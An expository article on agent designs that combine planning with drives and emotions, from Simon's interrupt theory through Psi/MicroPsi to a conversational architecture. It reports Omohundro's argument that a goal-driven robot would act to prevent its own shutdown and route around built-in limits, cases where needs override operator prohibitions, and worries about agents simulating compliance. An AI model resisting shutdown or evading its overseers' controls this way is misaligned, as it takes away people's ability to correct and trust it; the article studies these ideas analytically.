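# Artificial agents that combine goal-directed reasoning with emotions and drives

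## Why an agent with goals might also need drives and emotions

An artificial agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses what to do next. Most designs give the agent a goal and a method for working out how to reach it. A smaller group of designs adds internal pressures, resembling hunger or fear, that push the agent towards some things and away from others whatever its current goal. Researchers have proposed such designs since the 1960s, at first to explain how people think, and later to control robots and make advanced AI systems safer. Emotion-like states have also been found in language models that were not designed to have them, though none of this work depends on the agent feeling anything.

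A delivery robot illustrates why combining goals with drives and emotions might be useful and how it can cause trouble. An operator tells the robot to take a parcel to an address on the far side of town. Halfway there, its battery runs low. The robot can probably still reach the address, but it might not make it to a charger afterwards. If it turns back, the parcel will be late and the robot will have disobeyed an order.

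The operator's explicit order gives the robot a goal. The robot's route planner does *goal-directed reasoning*, which means it chooses actions by working out which of them would bring about a represented goal. In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, the psychologists Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) define a goal as a symbolic representation of a possible state of the environment that a system will try to achieve, and a plan as a sequence of steps that links the current state to that goal. The courier robot contains a description of the parcel at its destination, and the planner compares routes by whether they end there.

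The courier's battery charge, by contrast, is a *need*, a variable that the agent must keep near a target value. Some designs also treat certainty as a need. An *urge* signals to the rest of the agent how far the need is from its target. A *drive* is a standing internal pressure to act that grows as the need goes unmet, giving the courier a stronger and stronger tendency to head for a charger. Keeping variables within a target range is called *homeostasis*. A homeostatic robot with a full battery has no reason to look for more charge, whereas a robot that maximised its stored energy would keep collecting it as long as more was available.

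Emotions are harder to define. Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, complained that the everyday word mixes up motives, attitudes and moods, and preferred to start from the wider category of *affect*. Sloman argued that this category includes both fear of a stampeding herd and a general preference for saving effort, which have too little in common to both be called emotions. Affect covers emotion-like states that evaluate a situation and change how the agent processes it or acts. Researchers often describe these states by their valence (how good or bad) and their arousal (how intense). Many computer models produce them by *appraisal*, which means judging how an event bears on the agent's goals, including how desirable, likely or controllable it is. For example, a closed road matters to a courier with a parcel to deliver but not to a parked one. *Approach* and *avoidance*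 are the tendencies to move towards what is rewarding and away from what is harmful.

The courier cannot drive to the address and to the charger at once, so it needs a way to choose between them. *Arbitration* is the rule or process that determines which goal, drive or module controls behaviour when they conflict. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) describes an early example, Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that played a fast arcade game. The game moved too quickly for planning, so Pengi proposed several actions that suited the current scene, and an arbitration mechanism picked one.

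The courier may not need anything beyond a good planner. The planner could treat "do not run flat" as one more condition on an acceptable route.

### Simon's argument for an interrupt

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, worked out how much a planner can do without emotion and where it fails. Simon (1967) wrote *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* in reply to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had objected that human thinking is always associated with feelings and almost always serves several motives at once, while computer programs had no feelings and did not serve several motives. Simon agreed that most programs of the time seemed to have a single top-level goal. The paper is about people, but its argument starts from constraints that a machine can share.

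Simon begins by treating the human nervous system as a serial processor, which does only a few things at a time. In a tenth of a second, roughly the time of the simplest reflex, mental processes affect only about seven familiar symbols, and memorising a single pair of nonsense syllables takes about 30 seconds. Simon also doubted that a highly parallel system could behave coherently. If two components use each other's results, each must keep track of how recent those results are, and the more they interact, the more tightly they must be coordinated. The coordinator would then be a serial system. Someone who rejects this account of the brain can still accept the next steps of his argument because, as Beaudoin and Sloman point out, agents also face external limits, such as being unable to be in two places at once.

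The natural way to control a serial processor is with a hierarchy of programs. Simon's example is a program for walking to the 1400 block of a street, which alternates between a program for walking a block and another for crossing an intersection. The block-walking program consists of left and right steps. Every step serves the program at the top, so the system looks single-minded.

For the system ever to do anything else, its programs must be able to stop. Simon gives four stopping rules:

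- Achievement: a chess program looking for checkmate finds it.
- Satisficing: the result is good enough, such as any move that wins at least a pawn.
- Impatience: the program has used up its time, and perhaps takes the best option so far.
- Discouragement: the program has tried a certain set of methods and they have all failed.

Two of these have emotional names, but each is only a condition for handing control back to the level above.

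Once programs can stop, a serial system can serve many needs by queuing goals. A drive evokes a goal, such as finding food, which waits until the current program ends. Needs that recur regularly, such as sleep, can have fixed time slots instead. A single goal can also include several criteria. Simon's example is a gentleman who satisfies his hunger by eating legally obtained roast beef, in a dinner jacket, with a knife and fork. The dinner jacket could equally be called the goal and the food a constraint on it. A planner can handle the courier problem in the same way, by choosing a route that delivers the parcel without draining the battery. Simon concludes at this stage that a serial processor can respond to multiple needs without any special mechanism for emotion.

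Queuing works only if the agent's needs take up, on average, a small fraction of the available time, and if each goal arises early enough for the agent to achieve it before survival depends on it. Hunger, for example, has to begin while the agent still has enough stored energy for the expected search for food. Both conditions hold in a mild environment, but in a harsher one some needs have deadlines, and a goal at the back of the queue can miss its deadline while the agent finishes its current program. If the courier plans to recharge after the delivery, it is queuing its goals, and the plan fails if traffic is worse than the plan allowed for.

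Simon therefore adds an interrupt system. One process must run continuously, or nearly so, to notice conditions that call for interruption. It can run in parallel with the main program or take very frequent turns on the same processor. When it finds an urgent, high-priority need, it must be able to set the current program aside. The agent may later resume that program or abandon it.

For bodily needs, Simon describes each drive as having a threshold and a level that rises with the hours of deprivation, generally faster when the body stores less of what it needs. When the level passes the threshold, the goal becomes urgent and interrupts whatever is running. For the courier robot, the threshold has to trigger the interruption while there is still enough charge to reach a charger, but not so early that the robot abandons deliveries it could have finished.

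Simon distinguishes three classes of need that require this kind of real-time response. Uncertain events in the environment produce "loud" stimuli that signal danger, such as a sudden noise. Physiological needs produce internal stimuli, which usually signal that some reserve is about to run out. Cognitive associations also produce loud stimuli, but from memory and without any outside event, as when a thought arouses anxiety. For a courier, the three could be a van pulling out, the battery running down, and the planner retrieving a record that the bridge ahead closes at six.

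The last step is to identify the interruption with emotion. Sudden, intense stimuli disrupt the electrical activity of the brain, which Simon interpreted as one set of goals replacing another. They also arouse the body, and people who undergo them report feelings. Simon thought the change of goals caused the arousal, which in turn caused the feelings, but he largely set the arousal and feelings aside. He defined emotion by its function, as the mechanism that lets a serial processor respond to urgent needs in time. The evidence for equating interruption with emotion is mostly that these effects occur together. Simon acknowledged that his definition probably does not cover everything people call emotion, such as the intense response some listeners have to music. No one had built the full system. The closest was EPAM, a simulation of rote learning that could stop studying one syllable when the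 apparatus presented the next.

Learning makes interruptions less frequent. A beginner on a bicycle who is holding a conversation keeps breaking off to look at the road. A practised cyclist has in effect learned a new program, "carry on the conversation while keeping your balance", and rarely needs to break off. Planning and interruption are therefore partial substitutes. The more conditions a planner anticipates, the fewer interruptions it needs, and those that remain occur mostly in unfamiliar and fast-changing situations. A courier that knew the town perfectly would schedule its charging stops and rarely set off its own alarm.

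In Simon's model, an order from outside has no special standing. Once accepted, it runs like any other program, and a drive that rises above its threshold can displace it. The only protection Simon mentions is a stronger original drive, which he suggests should make an animal less sensitive to interruption, in a discussion of how rats learn where a maze will shock them.

Oatley and Johnson-Laird built on this theory but thought it too narrow, because emotions often outlast the event that set them off. In their account, an emotion is a simple global signal, more like a hormone than a message, that puts the whole system into a mode and keeps it there. For example, anxiety arises when events threaten a background goal of self-preservation while the system is doing something else. The system then stops, watches its surroundings closely, and may try to escape. Beaudoin and Sloman objected that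 plans change all the time without emotion, and that people can revise even very important ones coldly.

### The attention filter and perturbance

An agent with an interrupt system, many needs and many sensors could spend all its time responding to alarms. From the late 1970s Aaron Sloman, and later Luc Beaudoin and others at the University of Birmingham, developed a version of Simon's theory in which the agent's current thinking is partly protected from interruption.

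In Beaudoin and Sloman's design, every new motive gets a level of *insistence*, a quick, rough estimate of its importance and urgency. A filter lets only motives with insistence above a threshold reach the slow processes that weigh options and make plans. The threshold rises when the agent is already busy with something important and urgent. Because the filter is meant to spare the agent from thinking about every motive, it has to be crude, and it will sometimes block a motive that matters or admit one that does not.

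The test case was a simulated nursery that resembles the courier's world. Robot babies wander around and can fall into ditches, injure one another or run out of battery. Simple robot nannies watch them and send signals to a nursemaid, an immobile machine that does the planning. A low-battery signal gets stronger as the charge falls, so it is an urge in the sense defined above. In one worked scenario, the nursemaid has dealt with an overcrowded area (signal strength 3) and is considering a baby with a low battery (strength 4). It then infers that another baby is missing, and the signal for this (strength 5) interrupts it. The nursemaid asks every nanny for a view of its area, arranges a later search, and returns to the low battery. Meanwhile, another baby's charge is running low, and the nursemaid does not attend to it. Beaudoin was still writing the program, so the scenario illustrates a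 specification rather than a result.

After a motive passes the filter, the planner can still assess it at leisure and may decide not to act on it. Beaudoin and Sloman distinguish two kinds of urgency. Terminal urgency is the time left before it is too late to satisfy the motive at all, as with catching the five o'clock train. Gradual urgency is a loss that builds up with delay, as when a student's paper loses five points for each day it is late. For the courier, recharging before the battery runs flat has terminal urgency, while delivering a late parcel usually has gradual urgency. Beaudoin and Sloman also deny that an agent can always score its motives on one common scale. One goal may benefit a person's health and another their friendships, with no shared unit for comparing them. If they are right, designers who use arbitration rules that add up weighted scores need to defend the assumption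 that the motives share a scale.

Filters can fail. A motive may keep breaking through, or tending to, after the agent has considered and rejected it. Beaudoin later named this state *perturbance*. *Mental Perturbance* (Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska, 2020) defines it as a state in which insistent motives tend to disrupt or otherwise influence an agent's higher-level control processes, even if the agent's reflective processes try to prevent it. *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes* (Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin, 1996) describes it as a partial or total loss of control of attention. Its main human example is grief, in which memories of the dead person keep returning however hard the mourner tries to work. A trivial example is a tune stuck in the head, which is insistent without being important or urgent.

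Perturbance is broader than Simon's interrupts in two respects. It is a disposition, so it can be present even while a demanding task keeps the motive from getting the agent's attention. It also covers more than interruption, since a motive can use up some of the agent's capacity or make its thinking slower and more cautious. Suppose the operator orders the courier robot to ignore its battery, and the planner complies. If the low-charge signal still reaches the planner every few seconds, the robot plans its route badly and arrives late, although it never chose to disobey.

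Beaudoin and colleagues compare mental perturbance to thrashing in a computer's operating system, a breakdown that nobody would design in but that can emerge when the machine has too many tasks for its resources. The original claim in *Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) was similarly that emotions arise when the processes produced by one motive disturb those produced by others. Sloman later rejected the common reading that intelligence requires emotions. He argued that intelligent agents with limited resources in a fast-changing world need mechanisms that make emotional states *possible*, but that the states themselves can get in the way of sensible decisions. Even sympathetic readers differed on whether intelligence requires emotions. In a commentary reprinted in Beaudoin's *More about the significance of mental perturbance*, the philosopher Margaret Boden praised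 the 1996 paper for arguing that no complex intelligent system could do without emotions, which on this view control and schedule its activity.

Much of this disagreement is about what "emotion" means. In Simon's sense, emotion is the interrupt mechanism, and there is a good argument that an agent with deadlines and limited capacity needs one. A very simple mechanism would qualify, such as a battery alarm that can override the current program. In Sloman's narrower sense, emotion is the disturbance that such mechanisms can cause, and an agent would often be better off without it. Perturbance remains a minority idea. Castelfranchi and Miceli (1996), in *Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"*, criticised the concept and the paper's treatment of self-control, and thought the paper reduced grief too much to a reorganisation of beliefs and plans. Beaudoin, writing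 three decades later, conceded that most theories of emotion still leave perturbance out.

### Self-preservation with and without a drive

A courier robot might interrupt a delivery to recharge because its designer gave it a drive to keep its battery charged, which is *built-in self-preservation*. A robot without that drive might still recharge because it can't deliver parcels with a flat battery. This is *instrumental self-preservation*, which means staying in operation because some other goal requires it. Beaudoin and Sloman make the same distinction for motives in general. A goal has derivative importance when it is a means to something else that matters, and non-derivative importance when it matters to the agent in its own right.

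The best-known argument about the instrumental kind comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, even if their goals were harmless. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of a robot that only plays chess. The robot can foresee some effects of its actions, and it picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal. It ranks outcomes with a utility function, which gives each one a number for how desirable it is. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so actions that allow a shutdown score very low, and the robot will act to prevent one. It doesn't need fear or a wish to survive to do this. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his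 nine-year-old nephew could follow the logic and explain it to friends.

Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", which can mislead. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains that they are instrumental subgoals, called drives because they appear in a wide variety of systems and take effect unless something explicitly contradicts them. They don't involve a need with a target value or pressure that builds up over time.

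The two kinds of self-preservation can look identical from outside, but they respond differently to a change of goal. If the delivery is cancelled, a courier with a built-in drive will still recharge, while one with only instrumental reasons has no further reason to unless it expects more deliveries. The instrumental reason also weakens if the courier learns that a second robot will take over the parcel, provided that its goal is for the parcel to arrive and not to deliver it itself. A homeostatic drive is satisfied once the battery is full, whereas instrumental self-preservation lasts as long as the goal does, which is not long for a single parcel. The argument for instrumental self-preservation is strongest for open-ended goals, such as that of Omohundro's robot, which values every future game of chess.

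Leaving out a survival drive therefore does not guarantee that an agent will accept being switched off, and resistance to shutdown is not by itself evidence of a survival drive. Omohundro also expected little from adding a drive that opposes what the agent's goals favor. He considered a machine with a built-in revulsion, something like nausea, against modifying its own code. If self-modification served the machine's goals, he argued, it would treat the revulsion as an obstacle and perhaps build a separate agent to run the modified program. This prediction assumes that the agent's reasoning can always get around the drive. Whether it can depends on how conflicts between the two are resolved, which designers have handled in very different ways.

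## Psi and MicroPsi: needs choose the goal, modulators set the style of thought

In Psi theory, which the psychologist Dietrich Dörner developed at the University of Bamberg, all of an agent's goals come from its needs, and the planner works out how to satisfy whichever need is currently dominant. Because the reasoner has no goals of its own, the conflict Omohundro described between a machine's goal and an added drive cannot arise in the same way. Joscha Bach's MicroPsi, which dates from 2003, turns the theory into a cognitive architecture, meaning a single program design that covers perception, memory, motivation and action.

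Dörner's group thought the best-known architectures of the 1990s had left out motivation. Detje, in *Die Einführung eines Affiliationsbedürfnisses bei PSI* ("Introducing a need for affiliation in PSI"), argued that two of them, ACT and Soar, behave in a goal-directed way but have no motives. Their programmers give them a goal, usually to solve the task at hand, and nothing in either system explains why it has that goal. A Psi robot, by contrast, looks for water because its water is running low.

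### From a need to a plan

Dörner's own program controls a simulated robot called James, a steam engine that has to find water and fuel on an island. Elkady (2006), in *The Simulation of Action Strategies of Different Personalities*, follows Dörner in comparing each need to a tank with a set level. The water and fuel tanks empty as the robot uses energy, and the tank for physical intactness drops when something damages the robot. Other tanks represent needs that aren't physical, such as certainty, which rises with correct predictions and falls with surprises, and competence, which rises with successful actions and falls with failures. An agent can also have an affiliation tank, which fills when it receives "legitimacy signals", such as a smile, showing that a group accepts the agent and will help it.

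In *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits*, Bach sorts the needs into physiological, social and cognitive groups. MicroPsi adds a social need for "internal legitimacy", which the agent meets by conforming to norms it has absorbed, and a cognitive need for aesthetics, which includes finding more orderly ways to represent the world. Bach does not include survival as a need. He treats it as an abstract concept, and expects an agent that keeps itself fed, watered and undamaged to survive anyway. MicroPsi therefore builds in self-preservation only through separate needs such as these. Switching off an agent whose needs are all met would not directly frustrate any of them, although the agent might resist if it had learned to associate shutdown with an unmet need.

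For a single need with target value *v* and current value *c*, Bach defines the urge as the distance between them:

urge = |*v* − *c*|

Each need also has a weight, which sets its importance relative to the others, and a decay rate, which sets how fast it drifts from its target when nothing happens. Two more parameters, gain and loss, set how strongly the agent responds when an event satisfies or frustrates the need. In Detje's settings for James, hunger and thirst both have a weight of 1. Hunger rises by 0.0004 per unit of time and thirst by 0.00046. Eating sunflower seeds lowers hunger by 0.4, and drinking from a puddle lowers thirst by 0.5. The program multiplies each need by its weight, so the weight is the highest strength the need can reach.

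Detje explains that automatic regulation acts on a gap first, just as a cold person shivers before reaching for a sweater. The program forms an intention to deal with the gap only if regulation fails and the gap is large enough.

To do so, the agent has to know what would help, and it learns this from pleasure and displeasure signals. In MicroPsi, a need that moves towards its target produces a pleasure signal, and one that moves away produces a displeasure signal. The signals link the urge to the situation in which they occurred. After James drinks from a puddle, for example, thirst is linked to puddles as a goal. A fall from a cliff would link the need for intactness to cliffs as something to avoid. Bach (2016), in *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture*, adds that learning also works backwards along the agent's record of recent events. The steps that led to the puddle become linked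 to thirst too, and together they form a plan that the agent can reuse. (Some later robots go further and define reward itself as the reduction of a drive.)

An urge combined with a situation that would satisfy it makes a motive. Several motives are usually active at once, and the program has to pick one to act on. Detje gives the strength of an intention as

strength = *F*(importance, competence, time window, current circumstances)

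Here competence is the agent's estimate of its chance of success, and the time window covers both how long the agent has left and how long the task will take. Detje describes *F* as a version of "expectation times value", in which an outcome counts for more if the agent wants it more and is more likely to get it, but does not write *F* out in full. A robot next to a puddle may therefore drink first even if it is slightly hungrier than thirsty, provided it knows of no food nearby. If one plan can serve several intentions, the program can merge them. Detje's example is an evening at a restaurant with friends, which deals with hunger, thirst and affiliation.

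Goal-directed reasoning starts once the agent has selected a motive. Elkady describes three levels. The agent first looks in memory for a routine that leads from the present situation to the goal. If it finds none, it tries to build a plan, either by choosing the known action that brings it closest to the goal or by working backwards from the goal. If planning fails, it explores, and as a last resort tries actions because they might change something. An intention the agent still cannot carry out goes back into memory unfinished. The failure also lowers the competence tank, which may produce a new intention to regain control of the surroundings, so a Psi agent can explore for reasons unrelated to food or water.

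### How the selection threshold prevents dithering

Always choosing the strongest motive has a well-known drawback. Suppose James is standing at a hazelnut bush with a hunger of 0.60 and a thirst of 0.58, and the nearest puddle is some distance away. Each mouthful of nuts or water lowers the matching need by 0.05, and the walk raises both needs by 0.03. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the two motives are equally urgent and equally likely to succeed.

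James eats one mouthful, and hunger falls to 0.55. Thirst is now the stronger need, so James walks to the puddle and arrives with hunger at 0.58 and thirst at 0.61. One mouthful of water brings thirst down to 0.56. Hunger is now stronger again, so James walks back to the bush and arrives with hunger at 0.61 and thirst at 0.59. James has eaten and drunk, yet both needs are worse than at the start. If this went on, the robot would break down even though the bush and the puddle could easily have kept it going.

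Psi prevents this by letting the active intention suppress its rivals. The *selection threshold* sets the strength of this suppression, and so how far a rival must exceed the current motive to replace it. With a threshold of 0.2, James eats five mouthfuls before thirst (0.58) exceeds hunger (0.35) by enough for James to leave. After the walk, James drinks nine mouthfuls and goes back to the bush with a hunger of 0.41 and a thirst of 0.19.

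The best threshold depends on the situation. If it is too low, the agent dithers between goals, and if it is too high, the agent may, for example, keep eating when something else is more urgent. Beaudoin and Sloman's attention filter has a similar purpose but acts earlier, before a motive reaches the planner.

### Emotions as combinations of settings

The selection threshold is one of Psi's *modulators*, global settings that change how the agent thinks but not what it wants. Arousal is the agent's general readiness to act. The resolution level sets how much detail the agent uses when it perceives, remembers and plans. A higher level makes these processes slower but more careful. The securing rate sets how often the agent pauses to check its surroundings.

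According to Dörner and Starker, in *Should successful agents have Emotions?*, the modulators respond mainly to two estimates: how unpredictable the environment is and how well the agent can cope with it. A sudden drop in competence raises arousal and lowers the resolution level. The agent then recalls fewer options, plans roughly and acts fast, taking more risks. Dörner and Starker say that this way of acting could be described as anger. The program needs no separate anger module, and "anger" is just a name for the combination. Bach describes several emotions in the same way:

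| Emotion | What brings it about | Settings and tendencies |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | The agent expects an event that would frustrate a need | Negative valence, arousal |
| Anxiety | The agent is uncertain and its competence is low | Negative valence, arousal, frequent checks of the surroundings |
| Anger | An obstacle, usually another agent, has blocked an active goal | Negative valence, arousal, low resolution level, high selection threshold, a shift towards punishing the obstacle |
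| Sadness | Every known way to an active goal is blocked, with no particular obstacle to act against | Negative valence, low arousal, less readiness to act, a greater need for affiliation |

*The Role of Motivation in Complex Problem Solving* (Güss, Burger and Dörner, 2017) applies the idea to a person who thought aloud while playing a fire-fighting simulation. The player could not work out how to fill the helicopters with water, said that it was "making me mad", and stopped comparing options in detail. A single transcript can only illustrate the theory, but the paper also predicts that when the needs for competence and certainty grow, arousal rises, the resolution level falls, and people pay too little attention to side effects and long-term consequences. If the same holds for artificial agents, an agent that is failing at a task would be more likely to carry out an instruction carelessly,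 even if its goal had not changed.

### Psi robots and human players on the island

The Bamberg researchers tested Psi with a computer game set on James's island, which has 45 places and 80 "nucleotides", fictional lumps of fuel. Human players steer a robot and must collect as many nucleotides as possible while keeping it supplied with food and water and out of danger. In the comparison runs, the Psi program steers the robot instead.

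Detje's *PSI plays "island"* compared 29 people who played for an hour with 19 Psi runs of 300 cycles each. Psi visited an average of 29.4 places and collected 41.8 nucleotides. The human players, who were paid by the nucleotide, visited 31.1 places and collected 39.0. Although the scores were similar, Psi moved around much more, while people spent more effort on the objects in front of them. In Detje's affiliation study, a later version of Psi collected an average of 25.7 nucleotides, fewer than human players, but broke down about as often as they did.

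Dörner and Starker compared 20 people with 20 Psi robots over two hours of play, using eight measures such as moves, breakdowns and nucleotides collected. They gave the robots different "personalities" by varying, for instance, how steeply arousal rises with a need. The canonical correlation between the two groups was 0.88. This statistic weights the measures to make the groups agree as much as possible, so with only 20 players and eight measures it tends to overstate the match. Detje also reports that Dörner could reproduce the behaviour of quite different individual players by changing Psi's modulator parameters. This flexibility makes a close fit weaker evidence that people work this way.

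A second comparison by Dörner and Starker shows more about what the modulators do. They ran the same 20 robots again with arousal and resolution level fixed at a medium setting. The robots whose modulators could vary collected far more nucleotides (*t* = 14.62) and broke down far less often (*t* = −7.96), although they visited fewer places. In this game, adjusting the style of thought to the situation worked better than keeping it at a medium level. An earlier experiment by Katrin Hille on a forerunner of the program had suggested the same. Dörner and Starker did not try other fixed settings, so part of the advantage may come from medium being a poor choice.

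### An order becomes one more need

In the island game, the researchers told the human players to collect nucleotides. They could not tell James to do so, because Psi has no mechanism for taking orders. Instead, they gave the robot a need for nucleotides. Whether James collected them or looked after itself depended on the weight of this need in a settings file. The researchers set it to 0.4, while the other active needs had a weight of 1, so the need for nucleotides could never become as strong as severe hunger or thirst.

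Detje tested how a competing need affects such a task by giving 20 robots a need for affiliation that nothing on the island could satisfy and comparing them with 20 ordinary robots. The new need rose to its maximum and, once in control, stayed there. The robots with this need changed motive without having satisfied any need 4.3 times per run, compared with 12.8 for the ordinary robots, and tried to plan 49.4 times, compared with 67.3. They collected 22.3 nucleotides instead of 25.7. The difference was not statistically significant, though Detje thought that the new need was overriding the weaker one for nucleotides. The robots still ate and drank, and they broke down no more often than the ordinary ones. In Psi, a low chance of success is supposed to weaken an intention, but here it evidently did not weaken it enough.

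Detje then put a teddy bear on the island and let the robots kiss it, which satisfied the need completely. These robots were more active than the ordinary ones, and with 27.3 nucleotides they did at least as well at the task. With eight teddy bears, breakdowns fell from 6.8 to 6.0 per run. The trouble had come from a need the robot could not satisfy, not simply from having one more need.

According to Bach, every goal a MicroPsi agent has serves at least one hard-wired need. An operator's order can become a goal only if the agent has learned, or expects, that following it will satisfy a need. Obeying might earn approval (affiliation), conform to a norm (internal legitimacy) or provide a success (competence).

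The agent's obedience would then vary with its needs. An agent that has just received a lot of approval has less reason to earn more, so praising it could make it less responsive to the next order. Needs can also outweigh a prohibition. If an operator forbids James to drink from a puddle, the ban can make drinking there less attractive, but thirst keeps rising and may eventually outweigh the ban. A designer could give legitimacy so much weight that thirst almost never wins, but then the robot might break down rather than ignore a trivial rule.

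An agent that works for approval may also find unintended ways of getting it. Detje expected Psi agents to learn to help one another, because in the planned version an agent sends out legitimacy signals when its own needs are satisfied. But if a third agent started to receive the signals that a lonely agent relied on, the lonely agent might work out the cause and adopt the goal of getting rid of its rival. These were predictions, since the robots still lived alone on their islands.

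### From island robots to conversation

Psi theory had little influence on computer models of emotion at first, because Dörner had formulated it within psychology. Cai, Goertzel and colleagues tried to change that in *Dynamics of a computational affective model inspired by Dörner's PSI theory* by formalising part of the theory, with some technical ideas from MicroPsi, and simulating it. Their line of work became known as OpenPsi. MetaMo, a more abstract framework by Lian and Goertzel, treats an agent's motivation as a pair of states, one for its goals and one for its modulators. An appraisal step updates the pair, and a decision step then determines what the agent does.

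Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, combine the two for agents whose world consists mostly of dialogue. A chatbot doesn't need fuel, so they replace bodily needs with competence, uncertainty reduction, affiliation, affinity (the quality of its rapport with the user), legitimacy, nurturing and aesthetic coherence. The agent keeps each need within a target band, and they warn that an agent that tried to maximise nurturing would resemble "some pathological caretaker".

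Their formula for the urge that comes from need *i* extends Bach's:

*u*ᵢ = *ω*ᵢ · *φ*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ − *n*ᵢ)

Here *ω*ᵢ is the weight of the need, *t*ᵢ its target and *n*ᵢ its current level. The function *φ*ᵢ is typically S-shaped, so small gaps produce little pressure and large ones a great deal. Mikeda and Goertzel call *n*ᵢ a deficit, but the formula makes sense only if *n*ᵢ is a level. The formula also has a single target, whereas the text describes a band.

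The agent runs through ten stages in every turn. One of their two example agents, CompanionAgent, guides people through meditation and reflection. When a student opens a session in distress, the stages go as follows:

1. **Perception:** the agent picks out signs of distress and retrieves the context of recent sessions.
2. **Need estimation:** nurturing, affinity and competence move far from their targets, while legitimacy stays normal.
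3. **Cognitive modulation:** arousal, resolution level and attention to the user all rise.
4. **Feeling:** the agent labels this combination of needs and modulators "concern".
5. **Appraisal:** it classifies the situation as user distress and an opening for an emotional response.
6. **Candidate generation:** it lists possible actions, such as empathising, guiding the student's breathing or staying silent.
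7. **Scoring and selection:** it chooses to empathise and then guide the breathing.
8. **Execution:** it turns the chosen action into words.
9. **Outcome evaluation and learning:** once the student has replied, it compares the change in its needs with what it expected, and becomes more likely to repeat an action that worked.
10. **Governor blending:** it limits how far its motivational state moves before the next turn.

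The modulators change before the agent has interpreted the situation, so the agent can interpret the same message differently depending on its state. Staying silent is also an action the agent can choose to serve its needs.

In stage seven, the agent combines a fast choice, which responds to the most pressing need, with a slow one, which compares the candidate actions against all its goals:

preference = *λ* · fast + (1 − *λ*) · slow

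Urgency and arousal push *λ* towards 1, so that someone in crisis gets a quick response. Ambiguity, uncertainty and risks to legitimacy push it towards 0. If careful checks of legitimacy happen mainly in the slow comparison, a user could reduce the influence of those checks by making a request seem urgent enough.

The slow comparison scores each possible action *a* by adding up its contributions to the agent's goals:

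Score(*a*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · (Πⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ)^(1/*p*ᵢ) · Πₖ (1 − *D*ᵢₖ)

For each goal *i*, the formula takes the geometric mean of the *p*ᵢ considerations in favour (*C*), reduces it for any objections (*D*) and multiplies it by the goal's weight. The geometric mean stops a very good feature from making up for a very bad one. Mikeda and Goertzel write that the objections have "veto-like force", especially on legitimacy and safety. As written, however, an objection under one goal reduces only that goal's contribution. Suppose competence and legitimacy each have a weight of 0.5. An action that scores 0.9 on competence but meets a total objection on legitimacy gets 0.45 + 0 = 0.45. Refusing scores 0.2 on competence and 0.6 on legitimacy, so it gets 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40, which is lower than the score of the objectionable action. For a real veto, the reduction would have to apply to the whole sum.

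### Individuation, transcendence and the stability condition

Above the ordinary goals, MetaMo places two "overgoals" that pull in opposite directions. *Individuation* favours self-preservation, a coherent identity and respect for safety limits. *Transcendence* favours exploration, growth and openness to revision. Mikeda and Goertzel expect an agent with only individuation to become rigid, and one with only transcendence to become reckless. The two overgoals also set how far the governor lets the agent's state move towards its newly computed value:

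step size = *α*₀ · (1 − individuation) + *β*₀ · transcendence

For example, with *α*₀ = 0.3 and *β*₀ = 0.2, an agent with individuation at 0.9 and transcendence at 0.1 moves 5% of the way in one turn, while an agent with individuation at 0.2 and transcendence at 0.8 moves 40%.

Individuation is a form of built-in self-preservation, although it protects the agent's character and safety limits more than its continued operation. Because it groups those limits with resistance to change, a strong setting would make it harder to talk the agent out of its safeguards, but could also slow the agent's response to a legitimate correction.

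MetaMo also imposes a mathematical requirement on the complete update, *F*. For any two motivational states *x* and *y*,

*d*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*y*)) ≤ *c* · *d*(*x*, *y*) + *ε*, with *c* < 1

where *d* measures how far apart two states are. This is a *contraction condition*. It requires each update to shrink the difference between two states by at least a fixed proportion, apart from a small allowance *ε*. If *c* is 0.8 and *ε* is 0.01, two copies of an agent that start 0.5 apart and go through the same updates will be at most about 0.1 apart after ten turns, and in the long run at most 0.05.

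A small disturbance therefore cannot grow turn by turn until the agent's motives are completely different, which is useful in an agent that holds long conversations. The condition does not guarantee good motives, since an agent that reliably settled into manipulating its users could satisfy it. It also does not strictly limit behaviour, because when two actions have almost the same score, a tiny difference in state can decide between them. Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that they have not finished connecting their scoring rule to the condition, so it remains an unproven requirement for their own design.

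### An untested design and its rivals

Mikeda and Goertzel report no experiments. They describe their work as an architectural synthesis with partial formalisation and say it is not a complete implemented system. CompanionAgent's conversation with the distressed student is a worked example on paper. The evidence from James's island does not automatically apply to their design, because it comes from a different program with different needs.

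Mikeda and Goertzel compare the design with three systems built on large language models. In Generative Agents (2023), simulated characters remember events, reflect on them and make plans, but their apparent goals come from how the language model interprets those memories, not from lasting needs. D2A (2025) gives an agent desires, but they say these are text prompts that do not depend on persistent deficits. It also lacks separate modulators and a way to learn from the outcome of an action. Inner Thoughts (2025) lets an agent reason in the background about joining a conversation, but reduces its motivation to a single number. These criticisms come from the designers of a competing approach, who credit Generative Agents and D2A with showing that memory, planning and internal desires improve behaviour, but cannot yet show the same for explicit needs and modulators.

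In Mikeda and Goertzel's design, the agent chooses from labelled actions before it produces any text. This leaves a record that a developer could use to trace a reply back to the needs and scores behind it. They still worry that a system might learn to simulate compliance while pursuing something else, so they keep every level open to inspection.

In this design, the agent perceives a user's instruction as part of its situation, and the instruction affects the agent by changing its needs. In the second example, ResearchAgent receives a request to summarise the literature on memory consolidation during sleep. The request is so broad that it raises the need to reduce uncertainty, so the agent asks a clarifying question before it searches. A good assistant would probably do the same, but this agent asks because a question scores best against its needs. The same calculation could lead it to refuse,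 stay silent or do something other than what the user wanted.

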